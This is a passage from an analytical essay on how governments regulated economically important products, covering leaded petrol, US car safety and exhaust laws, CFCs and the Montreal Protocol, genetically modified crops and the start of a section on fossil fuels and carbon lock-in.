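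The committee studied 252 people in about seven months. It compared drivers and garage workers who handled leaded petrol with others who did not, and with 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had used leaded petrol for two years at most. Some of those exposed to leaded petrol had slight damage to their red blood cells, but none had obvious signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It also warned that wider use over a longer time might cause chronic disease, and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never did the follow-up work, and the Ethyl Corporation paid for the later studies instead.

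### Was there a substitute in 1925?

The companies' main argument was that there was no alternative to tetraethyl lead. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that, as far as scientists knew, it was the only material available. At the conference, Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, admitted that alcohols and some other compounds prevented knock, but he said the industry could not get the same result in the great bulk of its fuel.

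Kovarik found much evidence against this in the companies' own papers. Midgley wrote in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock, and that other countries made "extensive use" of alcohol as a motor fuel. Petrol containing 10 to 20% alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol. A week before the conference, the Commerce Department had reported that two dozen other industrial nations routinely used alcohol in this way. In September 1925 Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, a form of benzene, were "equal or superior" to Standard's leaded petrol at preventing knock. Standard's own benzol blend was so popular around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with Ethyl.

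Kovarik may be inclined to favour alcohol, since he had written two books on biofuels before he took up the subject. But the letters are clear without his interpretation, and alcohol was not an obscure fuel. In his dissertation, *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993), Kovarik counted at least 152 American articles on alcohol as a fuel by 1925.

It is less certain that the substitutes would have been cheap on a national scale. A refiner would have needed one gallon of alcohol for every five to ten gallons of fuel, whereas a few grams of lead had the same effect. Benzene is poisonous too, and doctors have since linked it to leukaemia. A ban in 1926 would probably have made driving somewhat more expensive and slowed the move to powerful engines, but it would not have stopped people from driving. The conference's organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives but decided at the last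 minute that the subject was outside its scope.

### Why officials approved a young product

The United States depended little on leaded petrol when the committee made its decision. Drivers had just gone about eight months without new supplies, and New York City continued to do without it. Few jobs depended on the additive, and car engines did not yet need it. Most of the committee's leniency must therefore have had another cause.

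One possible explanation for leaded petrol's approval is the profit that the companies expected. The forecast of $36 million a year was enough to make three of the largest companies in the country organise, hire experts and send senior executives to Washington. Mancur Olson's argument about small groups with much at stake applies equally to future and present gains. Regulating a young technology may therefore be harder than Collingridge supposed, at least when its backers are already rich.

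Control of the research also mattered. The Bureau of Mines and the companies had produced most of the data, and the expert committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test to estimate lead emissions from exhausts. According to that test, 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. One member used this figure to calculate that the public's exposure would be tiny. When independent scientists measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead.

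Two rival explanations for late rules also apply. Many of the experts believed on principle that government should not prohibit a product without proof of harm. The Public Health Service could do little more than advise, and the committee left enforcement to the states. Cities and states with the power to act had used it within weeks of the Bayway deaths.

A defender of the claim might answer that the relevant dependence was on cars, and Rosner and Markowitz take roughly this view. They argue that the scientists could not separate their judgement from the demands of an economy built around the automobile. Their best evidence is a private letter from Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist at Ohio's health department. Hayhurst agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". But he was also secretly working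 for the Ethyl Corporation, and Rosner (2026) reports that he wrote an unsigned editorial in the profession's leading American journal vouching for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. The letter may therefore reflect his employer's interests as much as his own fears for the economy.

The argument has some merit, because a new product can benefit from the political influence of an older industry, and Howard tried to use that influence in his speech. But if dependence on cars counts as dependence on every fuel additive, hardly any new product of a large industry could serve as a test case.

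### Fifty years of growth

After 1926 the additive spread to almost every filling station. Carmakers built high-compression engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners used lead because it was the cheapest way to supply it. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Collingridge's account of lock-in fitted the case well by then, because refineries and tens of millions of engines had been designed around the additive.

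Meanwhile, industry financed nearly all the research on whether the lead was harmful. Its chief scientist was Robert Kehoe, who influenced safety standards (see the "Kehoe problem" above). He was simultaneously a university professor in Cincinnati, the director of a laboratory named after Kettering and the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years. He concluded that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. Even in the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5, which looked safe by his standard, but doctors now believe that no level is safe.

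Other researchers struggled to be heard. In 1943 Randolph Byers described behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue.

The first serious challenge came from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, clothing and his own hair. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. If this was right, Kehoe had mistaken a typical level of lead for a natural one. Patterson lost research funding and almost lost his job after oil industry members of his university's board complained to his dean.

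For most of this period, few officials were consciously sacrificing children's health to protect the economy, because the leading experts told them that leaded petrol did not endanger children. Profits from leaded petrol helped keep officials unaware of the danger.

### The carmakers change sides

In 1962 GM and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation to a small Virginia paper company. GM had already spent at least four years working on catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases by passing them over a metal such as platinum. It is unclear whether GM sold Ethyl for that reason, but after the sale GM, the country's largest carmaker, no longer profited from the additive.

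Public anger about dirty air led Congress to pass the Clean Air Act in December 1970. The act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM thought catalytic converters were the best way to comply. But lead coats and ruins the platinum in a converter, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

In 1925 GM told the government that cars could not progress without lead, but by the early 1970s it was planning cars that could not use leaded petrol. According to EBSCO, by 1971 carmakers had also fitted most of their major models with low-compression engines, which depended less on high-octane fuel, in anticipation of the new standards.

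### The rule that was "politically impossible"

The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated lead in two ways. One rule made sure drivers of new cars could buy unleaded petrol. The other, far more controversial, limited lead in the rest of the petrol supply to protect people's health.

The EPA had two of its newest employees write the health rule: Kenneth Bridbord, a young doctor, and David Hanson, who had just left graduate school. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better paid job, and that industry representatives tried to discredit Bridbord with the head of the agency. In late 1973 an Arab oil embargo caused long queues at filling stations, and removing lead would take more crude oil because refiners would have to replace the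 lost octane. Senior executives told the two men that removing lead was "politically impossible", and one high-ranking EPA official called them sacrificial lambs.

Much of the opposition came from inside the government, where the health, transport and commerce departments all fought the rule. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some health officials feared that the rule would divert attention from lead paint, which they regarded as the main danger to children. Bridbord and Hanson credit John Sawhill, the deputy director of the White House budget office, with saving the rule. An environmental group also sued the EPA for taking too long, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide.

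The EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973. It would have lowered the average lead content from 2.2 grams a gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams in 1979. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and a panel of three judges struck the rule down in January 1975. The full appeals court reinstated it on 19 March 1976 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The court held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act against a danger without first proving that anyone had been harmed. The judges were applying a recent law that required an agency to protect the public, whereas judges in the tobacco case of 2000 had to work with statutes in which Congress had protected the industry.

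At hearings on the EPA's first proposal, in 1972, the companies warned of lost profits and unaffordable petrol, and said the rule endangered as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson report that only one closed, a small and old one, and that the rule was only the stated reason. Bridbord and Hanson had written the rule, so they are not neutral judges of it. Some of the difference between the forecast and the outcome may also reflect the long timetable and the court delay, which gave refiners time to adjust. Still, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin, and it had frightened people within the government.

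The length of the regulatory lag depends on when the evidence became credible. The first binding national rule came in 1973, 48 years after the 1925 conference but only eight years after Patterson's paper, and it took another three years to survive in court. For most of those 48 years officials had little independent evidence to act on, although the longer figure fits the popular story better. Even in 1973 the EPA's case was incomplete. The agency admitted that it could not say precisely how lead in the air affected lead in the blood, and it relied partly on measurements of lead in dirt and dust near roads. Herbert Needleman did not publish his study linking lead in children's teeth to poor performance in school until 1979. The government therefore regulated a nearly universal product on weaker evidence than it had about cigarettes in 1964.

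### The attempt to relax the rules

The companies kept trying to reverse the rules. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group, lists attempts in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The 1982 attempt had the best chance, because President Reagan had taken office promising to reduce regulation. In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the lead limits, and in February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on whether to relax them for all refiners or just for small ones.

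In October 1982 the EPA tightened its limits on lead instead of loosening them as the White House had planned. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners had opposed the limits since the 1920s but now opposed the plan to loosen them. One plausible reason is that small refineries had enjoyed more lenient limits, and large refiners that had invested in producing octane without lead would have helped their competitors by supporting a further relaxation. If so, complying with the rule had given some companies a reason to defend it.

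The old rule was also flawed because it limited the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery sold. As sales of unleaded petrol grew, a refiner could put more lead into each leaded gallon. The 1982 rule set a limit of 1.1 grams per leaded gallon. It also let refiners trade, so one could exceed the limit if another stayed correspondingly below it. Newell and Rogers, in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading, together with a later provision that let refiners save unused allowances, cut the cost of compliance by hundreds of millions of dollars.

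### The 1985 calculation

By the mid-1980s the EPA was worried about drivers who put leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded, usually because it was cheaper. A 1983 survey found that about 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which destroyed their catalytic converters. In March 1985 the agency announced that it would cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July and 0.1 in January 1986.

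*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) provided the economic analysis. It estimated the cost of the rule by running a computer model of the country's refineries under the old and new limits and comparing the costs. It also estimated how much the rule would reduce the lead in people's blood, and predicted that in 1986 alone the rule would keep 172,000 children from exceeding 25 micrograms per decilitre, then the official level of concern.

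| Estimated effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Medical care and remedial teaching avoided for children | 600 |
| Damage avoided from other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Savings from better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| **Net benefit** | **1,316** |

The items do not quite add up because of rounding. The total leaves out the benefits of lower adult blood pressure, which would have added $5.9 billion, mostly for deaths avoided. Two new studies had linked lead to high blood pressure in men, but the EPA decided not to rely on them until other scientists had time to review them.

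According to these estimates, the savings on maintenance alone exceeded the whole cost of the rule, because lead corroded exhaust systems and spark plugs. Motorists as a group would have been better off without lead even if it had been harmless to breathe. Yet millions of them preferred it, since they noticed the price at the pump more than the cost of a new exhaust pipe two years later. Market share is therefore a poor measure of economic dependence. Almost everyone used leaded petrol in 1973, but the losses from giving it up gradually were modest.

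The analysis was probably not decisive in removing lead, although economists often cite it as a success for their methods. The Center for Progressive Regulation argues that it played a supporting role late in the process. The first health rule was already 12 years old, and the figures justified removing lead faster under an administration that disliked regulation. A final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

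### What caused the reversal?

Bridbord and Hanson doubt that the federal government could have regulated lead at all without the Clean Air Act and the EPA. The Public Health Service had no comparable power in 1925, which supports their view. But Congress created those powers in response to pollution, much of which came from cars. The car's success made people depend on petrol, but it also dirtied the air, which turned them against exhaust fumes. This fits Parson's observation that growth can help the advocates of control.

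Independent science was also necessary, because a regulator would have had almost nothing to cite while Kehoe's laboratory dominated the field. The science available in 1973 did not compel anyone to act, and it was sufficient only because the new law required evidence of danger rather than proof of injury. Stronger studies came later and mainly affected how fast and how far the EPA went.

Mielke gives the catalytic converter most of the credit for ending the use of leaded petrol. The converter divided the opposition, because a ban on leaded petrol was now in the carmakers' interest, and it guaranteed that new cars would not need lead. But it would have worked slowly on its own. Leaded petrol still made up 40% of sales in 1985, a decade after converters arrived. Schwartz and colleagues expected that without a new rule, leaded petrol's share would never fall below 20%, because so many drivers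 were putting it in cars built for unleaded.

Cheap substitutes made the change affordable, and by the 1970s refiners had better ways of raising octane than in 1925. But usable substitutes already existed in 1925, so they can't be the main reason the government reversed its decision. The bigger changes were in the law and in GM's interests. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, because the same act of Congress gave the EPA its authority and gave GM a reason to want unleaded petrol.

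On balance, the case counts against the strong claim. In 1973 senior people expected the rule to close refineries and worsen fuel shortages, and the government issued it anyway. The actual losses from removing lead were small, but politicians act on the losses they expect. The case fits the weak claim better, since the EPA had to phase lead out over more than twenty years, partly for the sake of older cars.

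Other countries' experience suggests converters were helpful but not essential. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union began taking lead out of petrol in the late 1960s, before cars had converters. Russia acted early in its major cities even though it was a large producer of lead. In every country that Angrand and colleagues examined, average blood lead fell as lead came out of petrol. In the United States, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and the turn of the century.

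The rest of the world acted slowly despite good evidence and cheap substitutes. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out, estimating that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. In 2001, twenty-five sub-Saharan countries joined a plan to clean up the air in African cities, and many had removed lead from petrol by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost half a century after the first American health rule. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

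## Cars, CFCs and modified crops, 1966 to 2026: how commercially important products met new rules

Cigarettes and leaded petrol are famous largely because governments regulated them late, so they are a biased sample. American cars help correct for that bias. In 1966 and 1970, when cars were a bigger part of the US economy than they are now, Congress passed strict laws on car safety and exhaust fumes. Only one member voted no across the four main votes on those laws.

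American factories built 46% of the world's vehicles in 1965, according to ITIF's *Explaining the Relative Competitive Decline of America's Automotive Industry* (2026). FRED's *Gross domestic product excluding motor vehicle output* (2026) and DBnomics' *Motor vehicle output* (2025) together imply that vehicles made up 4.0% of the US economy in 1967 and 4.7% in 1968, compared with 2.5% in 2024. Those shares exclude petrol, repairs, insurance and road building. They also don't measure how much people relied on cars, which millions needed to get to work.

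### The 1966 safety law

Road deaths in the United States rose from 33,500 in 1946 to about 49,000 in 1965. The number of vehicles nearly tripled in that time, to about 90 million, so deaths per vehicle roughly halved. Politicians reacted to total deaths, so the growth in car ownership helped advocates of regulation, as Parson would expect.

For most of those twenty years, officials thought the answer was better drivers and left the matter to the states. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, Harry Truman had tried as a senator to set national requirements for driving licences, but the House rejected the idea to protect states' rights. Licensing tests would have cost carmakers very little, so the industry's size does little to explain that defeat. Deference to the states probably explains much of the later delay too.

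The industry's economic importance did come up when Representative Kenneth Roberts proposed safety standards for cars bought by the federal government. An association of state motor vehicle officials objected that the standards would probably cause "serious injury to the economy of this Nation". Congress passed the bill anyway in 1964, but the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the resulting standards mostly covered devices that carmakers already sold as optional extras.

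Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. He argued that drivers would always make mistakes, so engineers should design cars that protected people in a crash, for example with steering columns that collapsed on impact. The book attracted little attention at first. Then, in March 1966, newspapers reported that General Motors had hired private detectives to find discrediting information about him. They had questioned his acquaintances about his personal life and asked whether he was anti-Semitic. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to a Senate subcommittee on national television on 22 March, and the book became a bestseller.

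Congress was already working on car safety before the scandal. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on road safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book appeared (Levin Center, *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*, 2022). On 2 March 1966 President Johnson proposed a bill that would have allowed, but not required, the government to set safety standards. The administration expected Congress to balk, according to Time's *Toward Safer Cars*, but members complained that the bill was too weak. Joseph Califano, Johnson's chief domestic adviser, told the LBJ Library (1989) that the key players were Senator Warren Magnuson and his staff, and that Nader was important but much less so than he later became. The scandal probably did more to make the law strict than to get it passed.

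Carmakers offered to police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman, Time reported. They also proposed amendments that, in the Justice Department's view, would have left the timing of new safety devices largely to the industry. The Senate rejected the amendments and passed a bill with mandatory standards by 76 to 0 in June. The House passed its own version by 371 to 0 in August, according to the University of Delaware. Henry Ford II then warned that if his company could not meet the first standards, "we'll have to close down", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*, but the company met them and stayed open.

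The companies did win one concession. Califano recalled that the White House had wanted criminal penalties for violations but lost them in the Senate, and the final act relied on fines. Even so, new cars soon had to have shoulder belts, dual brakes, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that Nader helped to found, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. That estimate is surely too high, because deaths per mile were already falling before 1966.

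The carmakers' heavy defeat is surprising, because there were only four big companies, each with a huge stake, and Mancur Olson's theory predicts that such a group will organise easily. But an industry can be economically powerful before it has learned to use that power in politics. The carmakers had little presence in Washington, perhaps because the federal government had hardly ever tried to regulate them.

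### The 1970 exhaust limits

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, according to Pop History Dig. If the accusation was right, part of the delay came from a private agreement between companies, not from politicians' reluctance to regulate.

The Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0 in September 1970, and the House vote was 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine. Even Robert Griffin, a Michigan senator who firmly supported the car industry, made only a nominal protest before voting for the bill, Time (1970) reported. The act gave carmakers about five years to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 90%, and six years for nitrogen oxides. Nobody yet had a proven way to do this in mass-produced cars, so Congress was setting targets to force engineers to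 find one. The EPA could suspend the deadlines for one year.

Some engineers welcomed the pressure. Johnson writes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the act in 1970. Myers argued that individual buyers would never choose to pay more for a cleaner car. A buyer pays the whole cost of a cleaner engine but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so a company that cleaned up alone would lose sales to its rivals. A rule that binds every company removes that problem.

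As the deadlines approached, the industry campaigned hard for more time. Senator Edmund Muskie, who had sponsored the act, complained in the Congressional Record's *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973) that members had been overwhelmed with messages about the standards for 1975 and 1976 models. The EPA granted a one-year suspension in 1973. That December, even during the Arab oil embargo, the Senate refused by 67 votes to 19 to postpone the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon standards until 1978, despite President Nixon's support for the delay, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1973 Scorecard Vote* (1973).

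By 1976 support for the standards had weakened. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress*, the House voted 224 to 169 for an amendment by John Dingell, a Democrat from the Detroit area, to freeze the existing standards through 1979 and delay the full cuts until 1982. The bill did not become law, but Congress passed a milder delay in 1977. In that year's debate, according to the Congressional Record, a senator who thought the companies had acted in good faith gave figures for what they had achieved since 1970.

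| Pollutant | First model year for the 90% cut under the 1970 act | Reduction by 1977 | Requirement after the 1977 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 83% | Full cut in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 83% | Full cut in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 38% | Weaker limit in 1981 |

This case contradicts the strong claim. The car companies were late and missed the original targets, but within seven years they had removed most of two pollutants from the exhaust of cars, the country's most important consumer product.

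The weak claim fits the evidence better, because Congress postponed two targets and relaxed the third after carmakers pleaded hardship. But carmakers were most persuasive when their industry was in trouble. Vehicles fell from 4.5% of the economy in 1973 to 3.4% in 1975, and as sales slumped the carmakers asked for slower rules on both safety and pollution. Leonard Woodcock, the head of the car workers' union, joined them. Politicians have much less reason to fear that new costs will hurt workers when a company is making record profits than when it is already laying people off. Luger (2000), in *Corporate Power, American Democracy, and the Automobile Industry*, likewise dates the industry's recovery of political influence to the 1980s, by which time foreign competitors had taken much of its market.

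### CFCs: from a theory to a ban on spray cans

In the late 1920s, a General Motors laboratory team led by Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, developed the gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

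In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. There they break down and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

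DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked the government to wait two or three years for that research. A spokesman also said that businesses connected with CFCs employed over 200,000 people and contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy. Eight billion dollars was about 0.5% of the US economy in 1975. Even by DuPont's estimate, Americans depended far less on CFCs than on cars.

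Customers acted faster than the government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned nearly all of them. Pumps and other propellants worked well enough for most purposes. The lag was only four years, even though the evidence at the time was a theory.

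Refrigerants, foams and solvents were harder to replace, and regulating them took much longer. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, and DuPont helped to organise producers and users against them. Scientific estimates of the eventual ozone loss then fell from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s.

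This contrast is one of the better tests of the weak claim, because the chemicals and the damage they did were the same. CFCs in spray cans, which people could easily do without, were banned in four years, while other uses faced no comparable limit for well over a decade. The comparison is imperfect because the science looked weaker in the early 1980s than in 1978. But the shrinking estimates of damage applied to spray cans too, and European governments, with the same science, kept allowing CFCs in sprays while their producers took market share from the Americans.

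### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Models had predicted a slow decline over decades, so the finding alarmed scientists as well as the public. In mid-1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the models assuming that CFC production would grow, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company announced that it would support international limits.

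DuPont had little to lose from a CFC phase-out. The CFC market was worth about $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If DuPont still had about a quarter of that market, CFCs brought in about $700 million, a little over 2% of the company's annual sales of around $30 billion. The business was also not very profitable. The spray-can ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen after inflation in more than a decade.

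DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and it expected to charge five to ten times as much for them as for the common CFCs. They were also harder to make, so small producers would struggle to compete. But customers would not buy an expensive gas while a cheap one was available, so a market for the substitutes would exist only if governments restricted CFCs. Customers could afford the change because the gas was a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC and the substitute costs ten times as much, the refrigerator's price rises by $18, or less than 4%.

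The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required countries to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones with the cost. The United States later brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995.

### Business interest or science and diplomacy?

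Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests, the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation all helped to shape the treaty. Their strongest evidence is that DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, whereas the EPA wanted a phase-out within ten, and insisted that European rivals should gain no advantage. The company backed the treaty partly because US law might otherwise have been stricter. Falkner adds that business mattered even more after 1987. Governments never seriously considered developing the substitutes themselves, so the pace of the phase-out depended on what companies could produce.

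Diplomats gave a different account, with Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, hailing a new era of "environmental statesmanship". DuPont said that it had simply followed the science. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available. The reversal took three weeks, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. One executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had been preparing to sell substitutes since 1986.

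Commercial interest alone can't explain the timing. Low profits and potential substitutes both existed by the late 1970s, but DuPont at that time fought regulation and dropped its research. The new factors were the ozone hole and the prospect of strict rules at home. Settled science can't explain the treaty either, because the measurements that firmly linked chlorine to the hole came just after the signing. Most likely, alarm about the hole made some kind of regulation hard to avoid, and DuPont, which could make money under an international agreement, chose to support one.

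If the treaty was mainly meant to benefit DuPont, it only partly succeeded. Governments later went further than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and scheduled a phase-out of some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's new products.

### Modified crops: did light rules or adoption come first?

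Governments regulated cars and CFCs after they were already successful, but the United States chose its rules for genetically modified crops before they were on sale. In 1986 it decided to regulate them under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most foods made from them like any other food. Large-scale planting began in 1996, and by 2000 more than half of American soya was modified. The share is now above 90%.

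European countries took the opposite course. A 1990 law required specific approval for every modified organism before release. Europeans became much more anxious about food in 1996, when the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first American shipments of modified soya arrived that autumn. From 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops for about six years, and in 2003 it adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing. Its farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

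In the United States, the main regulatory decisions came four to ten years before farmers planted many modified crops, which suggests that light rules led to adoption. The same order in Europe suggests that strict rules kept planting low. Someone comparing the two in 2000 could easily have reversed cause and effect and concluded that the industry's size had weakened the American government's will to regulate. Expected profits may still have influenced the early American decisions, as they did with leaded petrol, because a government that wants a new industry can be lenient toward it before anyone depends on it.

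Dependence on modified crops may later have helped to preserve the light rules. Vermont's law requiring labels on modified food took effect in July 2016, and within weeks Congress overrode it with a national law that let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. Europe shows signs of dependence too. Its livestock farmers rely on imported soya, most of it modified, and the EU has approved dozens of modified crops for import while allowing almost none in its own fields. Some of that difference is reasonable, because imported animal feed can't spread its genes to neighbouring plants as a growing crop can, but fears about food safety would apply to both.

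The comparison is limited because nobody has found good evidence that approved modified crops harm the people who eat them, so American leniency may have been sound judgement. The case is better evidence of how rules shape an industry than of whether governments act on known harm.

In 2026 the EU loosened its rules for some newer crops. On 17 June the European Parliament approved the final text of a regulation on "new genomic techniques", chiefly gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. The regulation divides plants into two categories and keeps strict rules for those with more complex modifications, according to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026). Member states may still ban farmers from growing plants in the stricter category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament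 Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The rules apply two years after they enter into force.

Hardly any European farmers were growing plants made with new genomic techniques when the European Parliament voted to loosen the rules on them, so dependence on these plants can't explain the change. The Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists a competitive farming sector among its aims, and farmers' organisations had long asked for access to the technology. In this case, the wish for a successful industry, and perhaps the fear of falling behind countries that had one, did more to loosen the rules than dependence on an existing industry could have.

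### When large industries lose

A dramatic event helped in several of these cases. When General Motors was found to have hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a debate about car design became a story about a company bullying its critic. Similarly, "hole" was a more frightening word than "depletion" for the damage to the ozone layer. Yet the deaths at the Bayway refinery in 1924 were at least as shocking, and leaded petrol was back on sale within two years. The difference in 1966 was that senators had already spent a year gathering evidence and had a bill ready to strengthen. Scientists likewise reported the ozone hole after a decade of research and one earlier round of regulation. It is also easy to overrate such events, because people are more likely to remember the scandals that led to laws.

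Substitutes mattered more consistently, though the substitute was often an improved version of the same product. Carmakers met Congress's rules by adding seat belts and catalytic converters, and refrigerator makers met the Montreal Protocol's by changing the gas, so people could keep driving and using refrigerators. Removing lead from petrol worked the same way. People lost very little that they valued, even where they depended heavily on the product as a whole.

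Companies could also pass the cost on to buyers. Every carmaker selling in the United States, including importers, had to meet the same standards, so each could raise its prices without losing customers to a rival that had avoided the expense. In James Q. Wilson's terms, costs that looked concentrated on a few companies became diffuse once millions of buyers shared them. Passing on costs is harder in a slump, when higher prices drive buyers away, which helps to explain why the exhaust limits ran into trouble in the mid-1970s.

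Divisions within an industry made regulation easier but were not necessary for it. Johnson Wax broke with the CFC producers in 1975 and DuPont broke with its European competitors in 1986, which made it hard to argue that limits were impossible. American carmakers mostly stood together in 1966 and still lost, with no votes in their favour.

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 against expecting the ozone treaty to work as a model for global warming. Refrigerator buyers had barely noticed the cost of replacing CFCs. They predicted that the cost of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries, while the benefits would be spread across the world.

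## Fossil fuels, 1988 to 2026: climate policy in economies built on coal, oil and gas

In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Coal, oil and gas then supplied nearly nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy. They fuelled most power stations and almost every vehicle, heated buildings, and were used to make steel and fertiliser. Mining regions depended on coal wages, and some governments, including Saudi Arabia's, depended on oil revenue. France and Sweden had shown that nuclear and hydroelectric power could replace fossil fuels in electricity generation, but nothing comparable existed for cars, ships or steelworks.

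Many of Hansen's colleagues thought he had gone beyond the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. Even so, Finland began taxing carbon in 1990 and Sweden in 1991. The United States issued its first national limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2010, 15 years after the IPCC's finding, and repealed them in 2026. All these governments had access to the same science, so something else must explain why they acted at different times.

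### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, attributed the delay to machines and institutions developing together. Collingridge had described a self-reinforcing loop in electricity supply, and Unruh found another in American roads. Drivers pay fuel taxes, the taxes finance new roads, and the roads encourage more driving. The system also acquires technical standards, as well as engineering departments, trade unions and a highway lobby with an interest in its growth. Such a system can begin almost by accident. In 1885 the petrol engine looked less promising than steam or electricity because it was noisy and dangerous, but petrol was very cheap because refiners had it left over from making kerosene.

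Past investment in power plants commits a country to future emissions. For example, a 1,000-megawatt coal plant running at 60% of capacity on average generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. Each megawatt-hour releases roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the plant emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year, or 190 million tonnes over a 40-year life.

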